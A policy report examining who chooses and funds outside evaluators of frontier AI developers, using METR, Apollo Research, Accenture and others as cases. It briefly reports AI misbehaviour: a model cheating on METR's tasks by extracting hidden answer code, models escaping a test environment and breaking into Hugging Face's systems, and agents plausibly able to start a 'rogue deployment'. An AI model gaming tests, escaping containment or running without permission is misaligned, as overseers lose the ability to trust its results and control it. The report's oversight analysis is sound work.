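# Who should choose and pay the outside evaluators of frontier AI developers

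## Who tests frontier AI, who pays for it and who relies on the findings

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before releasing a model, and often while their own engineers are already using it, these companies test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it does what the people running it want. The companies' own staff do most of this testing, and outside evaluators do some of it. Evaluators are independent organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. They include METR, a non-profit; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Accenture, a consultancy; and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

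The people who must act on an evaluator's findings are usually not the ones who hired it. A committee of the developer's board may have to decide whether a launch goes ahead, a regulator whether the company has kept to the law, and a court whether it was careless. This report calls each of these an overseer. Overseers can seldom test a frontier model themselves, because they lack the specialists, the computing power and the access to unreleased systems. Users, investors and insurers are in the same position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that they bear the consequences of decisions they have little ability to scrutinise. All of these groups therefore rely on the evaluator, whose next engagement may depend on the company it has just reviewed.

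That dependence is a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias a reviewer's judgement, whether or not it does. Company auditors and credit rating agencies have worked under similar conflicts for decades. The arrangements in AI are still new, and Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

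### One evaluation from selection to report

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The case is useful because METR described the terms of the evaluation as well as the results.

Under their own safety frameworks, developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators and which ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects what these frameworks promise. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Some laws and codes now call for more.

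OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers every outside assessor compensation, as money or as credit for using its models, and that some decline it. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for the use of a model.

Someone must also decide what the evaluator may see. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a METR questionnaire and a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running a model as a coding agent. The guide was in line with OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published a month earlier,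 which said the company was advising evaluators on how to draw out a model's best performance and asking them to run at least one baseline through Codex.

Such advice has a sound technical basis, because the software around a model and the number of tokens it may use can greatly change the result. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. But this also means that whoever supplies the tokens and recommends the software influences the score. OpenAI's advice here would tend to reveal more capability, as a worried overseer would want, but nothing obliges a developer to give advice of that kind.

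METR ran its standard suite of software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if those attempts were excluded. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

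METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because the time horizon could not support that conclusion, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluation therefore relied partly on the company's own data. METR disclosed this, so readers can give the conclusion less weight.

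OpenAI's communications and legal team then had to approve the text. METR says the two sides informally understood that the review covered only confidentiality, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

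The last question is whether the evaluator gets another engagement, as METR did. Charnock and colleagues recount that in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Five powers run through this story:

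1. choosing the evaluator;
2. paying it;
3. setting the scope of the work and the access;
4. controlling publication;
5. deciding on renewal.

OpenAI chose METR as the evaluator, decided what it could see, could veto part of the report and controlled any further work. METR picked the tests, and its donors paid. The funding alone makes the arrangement look independent, but OpenAI's powers over the evaluation make it look much less so.

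The label "independent" tends to hide who controls a reviewer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) improves on it by grading that control on a four-step scale. The lowest step is self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, and then by a separate organisation that the reviewed company pays. At the top step, somebody other than the company appoints and pays the reviewer, who also has enforceable rights of access. These three conditions can be separate in practice. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol fits none of the steps, because the developer did not pay METR but did choose to admit it, and METR had no right to insist on seeing anything.

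Of the five, scope and access draw the most complaints from people who study the field. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites reports of developers limiting what evaluators may learn about a model and demanding very short turnaround times, and says outside evaluation as a whole depends on the goodwill of a few companies. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. METR's candour about GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore unusual, and other engagements may well have run on different terms.

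### Where the money comes from

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, provides the broadest count so far. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside models to describe the models' abilities, risks and tests. The study traced every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves roughly 165 from outside, or a little over two per card.

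The same few outside evaluators assess several developers, and some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study finds this concentration significantly greater than chance would produce. That is a weak test, because donors don't choose grantees at random, but the concentration does mean that one funder's change of mind could affect several evaluators at once.

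Because developers write the system cards, the count misses any evaluation that a developer commissioned and then left out of the card. The map of funding covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably understates the developers' share. The tally also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of investigation. Although the 68% is a fair guide to how often developers cite their own tests, it can't reliably show how much outside work influenced any particular launch.

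Developers can fund evaluators in ways other than paying a fee for testing. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI, a research group, to write 300 questions for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability on which outsiders compare models from many companies. Epoch AI had approached several other potential funders first. It explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owns those questions and can see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 held back. OpenAI's competitors did not have this access.

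The evaluators most often discussed in debates over independence are funded in quite different ways. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a policy of generally asking for fair market value. Accenture and Anthropic have a partnership to which both expect to commit large sums. METR is funded by donations, and the UK AI Security Institute by public money.

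| Evaluator | Who pays | What it also needs or receives from developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, among them foundations and the UK AI Security Institute; a small contract with the European AI Office | Access to models and internal information; free tokens |
| Apollo Research | Generally the party that commissions the work, at fair market value | Access to models, including their reasoning traces |
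| Accenture | No settled system; Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity | Access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Access to models; for a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI also provided the malicious queries |

Every evaluator in the table relies on developers for something. The government body works with what developers give it, and the evaluator that refuses their money uses free tokens from them to run its tests. Developers also set their own standards for independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also includes Anthropic's own list of its evaluators: METR, SecureBio (which specialises in biological risks) and Accenture.

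### When a reviewer has reason to keep quiet

Judging whether any of this matters requires a standard for a good review, and accounting research has a widely used one. Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) defines the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. By this measure, a reviewer that finds eight problems in ten and reports half of those it finds does no better than one that finds four and reports them all.

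The scope of an evaluation and the access the evaluator gets mostly affect whether it finds a problem. Who pays the evaluator and who decides whether to renew its contract mostly affect whether it reports what it found, and control over publication affects whether the report reaches an overseer intact. The choice of evaluator affects all of these, since a developer could pick one that is too weak to find problems or too timid to report them.

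The reporting half lends itself to a simple calculation. Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem and can either report it plainly or leave it out. Let *r* be the chance that plain reporting costs it the client, over and above the chance of losing the client anyway. Let *V* be the future value of that client. The expected cost of reporting is then *r* × *V*. Silence has a cost as well. Let *d* be the chance that somebody later exposes the omission, and *L* the evaluator's loss if that happens, through lawsuits, lost clients or a ruined name. The expected cost of silence is *d* × *L*. An evaluator that cares only about its own finances will report plainly when

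*r* × *V* < *d* × *L*.

In an invented example, the chance of losing the client by reporting (*r*) is 0.5 and the client is worth $4 million (*V*), so reporting costs the evaluator $2 million on average. The chance of exposure after staying silent (*d*) is 0.1 and the resulting loss (*L*) is $10 million, so silence costs $1 million on average. The evaluator is $1 million better off staying silent. Reporting would become the better choice financially if, with the other figures unchanged, *r* fell below 0.25, *V* fell below $2 million, *d* rose above 0.2 or *L* rose above $20 million. Most proposals for reform rely on changing one of these four quantities. Taking renewal out of the developer's hands lowers *r*, for example, and legal liability for a misleading report raises *L*.

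*V* is smaller than the fees because it includes only the profit from this client beyond what the same staff could earn elsewhere. An evaluator that turns work away therefore loses little if one client leaves. DeAngelo based her argument about size on the related point that an auditor with many other clients has more to lose if one of them catches it hiding something, and so has more reason to report. How far this applies to frontier AI is doubtful, because there are only a handful of developers to work for and the others would have to care about what the evaluator hid. A developer that wants a credible report will drop an evaluator with a reputation for softness, but one that wants an easy report may well hire it.

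Confidentiality also lowers *d*. If the evidence behind a finding never leaves the developer, few people can notice that a report omitted it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions. This is only a partial remedy, because readers know that something is missing but cannot check how METR interpreted it.

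*V* doesn't have to be money, either. An evaluator that charges nothing may still owe its reputation, recruits and donations to its access to systems nobody else can see. If losing that access would do it $4 million worth of harm, the result in the example is the same. Academics face this threat too; *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. A prominent evaluator is probably safer. If a developer shut out METR after a harsh report, people would ask why, and that should keep *r* down.

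The little evidence on *r* looks mildly encouraging. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. By October Anthropic was giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI also let METR back in soon after the report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. But these findings were fairly easy for the developers to accept, because Anthropic had good reason to want to know about the vulnerabilities and METR concluded overall that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the critical threshold. Neither case shows what would happen to an evaluator whose report stood in the way of a major launch, which is when *r* matters most.

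The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows it has found a problem and then weighs up what to do. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman disputed that assumption for company auditors in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). They argued that deliberate corruption is the smaller part of the problem, and that auditors with a stake in a client's goodwill gradually come to see ambiguous evidence as the client does, without noticing and while still believing they are impartial.

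Frontier evaluations leave plenty of room for unintentional bias. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270 depended on how METR classed the model's cheating. METR printed all three of its estimates. An evaluator with an interest in the result could have printed only one without lying, if it found one way of counting more reasonable than the others. Heavier penalties do little to prevent that kind of error, because a reviewer who sincerely believes the convenient reading thinks there is nothing to expose.

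## The case for letting developers pay their evaluators

Some evaluators accept fees from developers and try to manage the resulting conflict of interest. Apollo Research openly defends this practice, arguing that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. It treats fees from the commissioning party as an interim arrangement until other mechanisms look promising.

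The simplest argument for fees is that whoever creates a risk should pay to have it checked. The developer earns the income from a new model, and its decision to build something more dangerous makes more testing necessary. When a charity or a government pays for the tests, it is in effect subsidising the developer. Fees also rise with the amount of testing needed, since a company that releases six models in a year has to buy more than one that releases two. But this only shows that the money should come from developers. A tax on them would do that just as well, and somebody else could then pick the evaluator.

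The stronger argument for direct payment is that thorough evaluation takes far more labour than running a few benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, and to keep monitoring as these change. In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people are to spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. That is two person-years on one kind of risk at one company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work, in which outsiders get access much like an employee's, may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources. Developers can afford to pay for it today, without waiting for a legislature to act or a donor to renew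 a grant.

Probably the best argument for developer fees is that they can fund a more thorough search, and an evaluator can't report a problem it never found. Suppose a small evaluator funded by donations finds 30% of the serious problems and reports 95% of those, while a larger one funded by fees finds 70% and reports only 60% of those. The small evaluator brings 28.5% of the serious problems to light and the larger one 42%, so the larger one does more good even though it withholds more of what it finds. The weakness of this argument is that the risk of losing a client presumably rises with the seriousness of the finding, so the problems the larger evaluator leaves out may be the ones an overseer most needs to hear about.

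Defenders can also point out that companies already pay the accountants who audit their books, the specialists who try to break into their networks and the laboratories that test their products. Brundage and colleagues mention that companies routinely give all three sensitive information under controlled terms. But credit rating agencies also take fees from the borrowers they rate, and their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the standard example used to warn against the practice, so much depends on the safeguards that accompany the fee.

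### Apollo Research's rules

Apollo published its policy on conflicts of interest in November 2025. The reporting condition, *r* × *V* < *d* × *L*, gives a way to test each rule. In the earlier example, the client was worth $4 million, and reporting cost the evaluator $2 million on average, while silence cost it $1 million.

1. Apollo generally asks for fair market value. An ordinary fee keeps *V* lower than a generous one would. With so few buyers of frontier evaluations, though, it is hard to say what the market price is.
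2. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. Suppose the developer in the example offered a $1 million bonus for a clean report. Reporting the problem would then cost $3 million. The ban gets rid of the extra million but leaves the original $2 million.
3. Outside its evaluation contracts, it accepts no grants or investments from organisations for which it runs, or expects to run, evaluations. This stops *V* from growing. A $3 million grant that the developer might withdraw after a harsh report would raise *V* to $7 million, and the expected cost of reporting to $3.5 million.
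4. Any member of staff with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of that evaluation. The rule helps most with unconscious bias, because a researcher who owns shares in a developer has a personal reason to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. It does nothing about Apollo's own interest in keeping the client.
5. It turns down work that would misrepresent its research or results. A public promise like this gives critics something to hold Apollo to, which may raise *L* a little, but Apollo itself decides what counts as misrepresentation.

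None of these rules affects *r*. A developer that dislikes a report can pay Apollo's invoice in full and hire another evaluator next time. In this respect, a fixed fee followed by a renewal decision resembles a delayed contingent fee.

In January 2026, after it published the policy, Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Such a company can sell shares, so the ban on investments from developers matters more than it would for a charity. Outside capital could help Apollo survive the loss of a client. But investors usually want growth, and in a market with so few buyers that means keeping nearly all of them. The public purpose gives directors some legal protection if they put an honest report ahead of a contract, but Apollo could still lose the client.

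### Rules for every evaluator

Apollo's rules bind only Apollo, but the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to set terms for the whole field. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories ask that developers neither own nor govern the organisations they embed, and that these organisations keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest and accept no reward that depends on their findings. They also ask that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as one example of how to codify such terms, and notes its early adoption by METR, SecureBio and the non-profit evaluator Transluce.

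The Forum's ban on other business keeps *V* down, much as Apollo's ban on grants does, but it covers more. It would exclude a consultancy that resells a developer's products, which Apollo's ban would allow.

The signatories also address *r* directly. They want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and "funding mechanisms" that assure evaluators they will still have money after an unflattering report. They don't specify the mechanisms, but if the developer is still to pay, the obvious candidate is a long contract that it can't cancel. Suppose the $4 million in the example is spread evenly over four years, and the developer has to pay for the first three whatever the evaluator writes. Only $1 million is then at stake. Reporting costs the evaluator $500,000 on average and silence still costs $1 million, so it does better by reporting. But this protection weakens as the contract nears its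 end, because the evaluator could then lose the next contract by reporting, and silence soon becomes the better choice again.

The letter sets no limit on how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer, though company auditors do face such a limit. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, a firm needs extra safeguards if a listed client provides more than 15% of its fees for two years running, and it must give up the audit if this continues for five years. Under a similar rule in AI, no single developer could put an evaluator out of business by leaving. But the rule would be very hard to meet, because an evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven of them, all paying roughly the same amount. In practice, a strict cap would push evaluators towards donations, government contracts or ordinary corporate work. That may not be a bad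 thing, but it departs from the idea that developers' fees can sustain the field.

Brundage and colleagues propose several further safeguards:

- Compulsory disclosure of financial relationships would mainly tell readers when to be suspicious. It might raise *d* slightly, because journalists and rivals would know where to look.
- Cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would make it harder for an evaluator's staff to treat the client as their next employer. For an individual researcher that job offer may be a larger part of *V* than the contract.
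- Standard terms of engagement would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. This is the proposal most likely to lower *r*, since a developer gains less by dropping a strict evaluator if the replacement has to work under the same terms. It could still look for one that reads the evidence more kindly.
- An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. If it checked evaluators' work it would raise *d*, and the threat of losing accreditation would raise *L*.

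Brundage and colleagues do not treat these measures as a complete answer. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

### Accenture's work inside Anthropic

The largest test of developer funding began on September 18, 2026, the day the Forum published its letter, when Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It will evaluate Anthropic's models, red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can also observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to employees. Anthropic thinks this should let them check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

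Each company is to put in $1 billion over five years to build capacity, so some of Anthropic's share could go to things other than fees for Accenture's services. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, described the companies as committing the money, while Anthropic wrote that each expects to invest it. An expectation is easier to abandon after a bad report than a commitment is. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, which suggests that investors thought the relationship was valuable.

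Accenture has other reasons to value it. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to promote the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff and to give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. Anthropic said the first joint products would be for the public sector and regulated industries such as finance and health care. By the time of the evaluation agreement, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

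This commercial partnership raises *V*, because Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract. It also creates a cost that the reporting condition leaves out. If Accenture published a damning report about Claude, businesses might stop buying Claude from Accenture, which would hurt Accenture even if Anthropic took the criticism well. The arrangement seems hard to reconcile with the Forum's rule against other significant business, unless the threshold for "significant" is very high.

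Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations, which is plausible for risks that arise in ordinary corporate use. Accenture also has revenue of about $70 billion a year. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to around $200 million a year, or 0.3% of that revenue, so Accenture could end the agreement without much trouble. The people at Faculty who write the reports might find that harder, because the agreement probably matters far more to their unit than to the company as a whole.

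Anthropic itself doesn't defend direct payment as the right long-term system. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, and is paying evaluators directly because neither exists yet. In October, Anthropic also listed financial and operational dependence among the things an independent evaluator should avoid.

### Whether reputation is enough

Nearly all the safeguards let a developer drop a critical evaluator. Defenders can reply that an evaluator will stay honest anyway to protect its reputation, as DeAngelo argued about auditors with many clients.

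This reply can be put in numbers. Suppose an evaluator has *n* clients, each worth *V*, and that exposure would cost it all the clients it had not tried to protect. Its loss *L* is then (*n* − 1) × *V*. The reporting condition becomes

*r* × *V* < *d* × (*n* − 1) × *V*.

*V* cancels out, which leaves *n* > 1 + *r*/*d*. With the earlier figures of 0.5 for *r* and 0.1 for *d*, the evaluator needs at least seven clients before reporting pays. That is a lot when only a handful of companies build frontier models. The calculation also favors the defenders, since it assumes that every other client would leave.

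Accenture has thousands of clients, so it easily passes the threshold on paper. But most of them hire it for work unrelated to AI safety, and a bank might not change consultants over a softened report about Claude.

A higher chance of exposure would help more. If *d* rose from 0.1 to 0.2, four clients would be enough. The Forum's signatories want developers to embed several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. This could raise *d*, because an evaluator takes a bigger risk in leaving something out if another team has seen the same systems and may publish it. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI includes a weaker protection of the same kind. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers will at least be able to tell where it couldn't look.

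For reputation to work, then, somebody has to be in a position to catch the evaluator, and the developer usually decides who that is.

### Regulatory markets

A government could instead check the evaluators that developers pay. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose requiring developers to buy oversight from state-licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate developers. They first circulated the idea in 2019, well before AI companies had the money and influence they have now.

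The proposal is meant to fix two problems. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and industry bodies that do have it lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Hadfield and Clark therefore divide the job:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be numerical, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or general, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents in self-driving cars.
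2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that they can achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations.
4. The government audits the regulators and sets rules for competition between them.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better oversight tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. They doubt the public sector would build such tools itself.

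In the reporting condition, government audits raise *d*, and *L* is much larger for a regulator that could lose its licence than for one that could lose only its reputation. The developer also can't avoid a harsh regulator by having none. But it may be able to switch to another, so *r* could remain high, and competition could make matters worse if regulators win customers by being lenient. The licence has to set a minimum standard, and the government must be able to tell when a regulator has fallen below it.

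Judging a regulator by its results is feasible for self-driving cars or hiring software, which produce accident rates and hiring figures to check. It is much harder for the gravest risks from frontier models. A regulator that had overlooked a model's ability to help build a biological weapon might have a spotless record until somebody used that ability. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach will not suit every circumstance, and this looks like one of the difficult cases.

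The government could also require its consent before a developer changes regulators. The developer would still choose its first regulator and pay the bills, but it could no longer dismiss one for writing a critical report.

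## The case for evaluators that take no money from developers

METR deals with the conflict of interest in developers' fees by refusing them. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier company employees, so an employee presumably can't get round the ban by asking a charitable fund to send the money. METR was once open to gifts from individual employees, provided that senior decision-makers gave nothing and the total stayed below half of its funding. The current policy doesn't mention former employees, who may still own a lot of company stock.

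METR's donors include the UK AI Security Institute, individuals, pooled philanthropic funds, and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, the conference organisation. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) gives METR's share as about $17 million of the roughly $38 million for a joint project with RAND, an American research organisation.

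An evaluator's staff can have conflicts of interest even if the evaluator takes no money from developers. METR's written policy commits it to reducing such conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test from the policy. METR must write down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff on an assessment, then ask whether publishing them would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is broad enough to cover shares, a spouse's job or an old friendship. But METR applies it to itself, and people tend to trust their own motives more than a stranger would.

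### Free tokens

METR accepts free tokens from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product developers sell. Gyges thinks METR could resell its supply for many millions of dollars, but is sure it never would.

That figure is plausible. If METR ran one model 1,000 times and used 100 million tokens each time, the larger token budget in the UK AI Security Institute's test, it would spend $500,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. METR also tests models from several companies.

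How much this matters depends on what METR would do without the tokens. If a developer withdrew them after a harsh report, METR could buy tokens for public models like any other customer, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model. In the earlier example, the evaluator did better by reporting if the client was worth less than $2 million to it. Here, the developer's worth to METR is the value of the tokens plus the value of the access.

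Paying full price would be odd, because charities would be giving money to some of the world's richest companies to test those companies' products. It would be better to require developers to supply the tokens free. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly does this. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the code requires developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing. This requirement leaves a developer less room to use free access as a reward, although it may still be able to choose who gets it.

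### What refusing payment protects

METR says it relies on donations because independent funding helps keep its research accurate and has been crucial to pursuing the research directions it finds most promising.

The more familiar reason for evaluators to take no money from developers is accuracy, since an evaluator that earns no fee has a smaller *V* to protect. The freedom to choose what to study may matter just as much, because an evaluator can only study questions that someone will fund. METR's *Why donate?* lists, among the work that donations made possible, a randomised trial that companies selling AI tools had little reason to commission. The trial found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimate how much AI tools help them.

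Donations also paid for METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using their most capable models internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR thinks periodically reviewing a whole company is much more promising for this kind of risk than reviewing each model at its release. A developer that wants an evaluation for next month's launch would probably not have ordered a study designed that way.

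A ban on money from all AI companies also keeps a developer's rivals from holding a financial stake in its evaluator, which narrower rules can allow. Under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, the developer under review may not control the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard doesn't expressly forbid control by a rival developer. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the work. There is no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but an evaluator that followed METR's rule would not have taken the investment.

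FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, accepts money from developers but limits the amount. It says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies. It caps its total income from these developers, including money from charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of its annual revenue, so it could lose them all as clients and keep at least 90% of its income. This seems a reasonable answer to the complaint that free evaluation is a gift to the developer, but it only works for an organisation with plenty of other income.

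### What it costs

An evaluator that refuses developers' money still has to compete with them for staff. METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". But a non-profit cannot offer shares, which at a fast-growing company can be worth far more than a salary. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that auditing needs, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away. METR has said that fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree, and it credits donors' support for several of its 2026 hires.

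The budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits, gives a rough idea of what evaluation staff cost. In January 2026 AVERI had $7.5 million and was trying to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, METR's staff of about 35 would cost around $16 million a year, so the $17 million from The Audacious Project would last about a year. The $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to put into its partnership with Accenture would pay for about 430 people. Donors would struggle to provide even a fraction of that for every developer.

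### Gifts from developers' employees

AVERI has looser rules than METR about who may donate. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded it. AVERI accepts credits for using developers' models but no cash from the companies, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). However, Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute's donors include several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies, and that no donor provides a majority of its funding.

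Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. He has a point, since an engineer who worries about an employer's safety practices has few ways to act on that concern, and METR's ban rules out one of them. Excluding executives also keeps out the people most likely to decide whether a developer works with an evaluator again. But ordinary employees often own shares too, and a harsh report could lower their value. This conflict of interest matters less for AVERI than it would for METR, because AVERI is mainly a think tank and plans only some pilot audits.

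Donations from developers' employees matter more for Transluce, which evaluates models. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce could truthfully say that it took no money from developers as organisations that year, even though their employees supplied 38% of its revenue. A damning report on Claude could upset many of the Anthropic donors at once, even though they give as individuals.

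### Whether METR is still too close

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators "such as METR" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges responded that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that METR's refusal to take cash did little to change this.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that METR would probably have to withdraw under the same standard. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.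 This would be sensible, because METR would no longer be the one judging whether a reasonable outsider would see a conflict.

Friendship and career prospects can bias a reviewer even if the developer pays the reviewer's organisation nothing. Bak-Coleman found an example in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. AEF-1 requires evaluators to say whether anyone on the team simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor, and METR could correctly answer no. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the report had several plausible interpretations, and an evaluator hoping for a job at the company might lean towards its interpretation without noticing.

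AEF-1's question also doesn't cover people who have just left a developer. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

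A four-year ban on such people would deprive a small field of former employees, who know where to look for problems. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a milder rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an evaluator could let someone who recently left OpenAI gather evidence about the company but have colleagues draw the conclusions.

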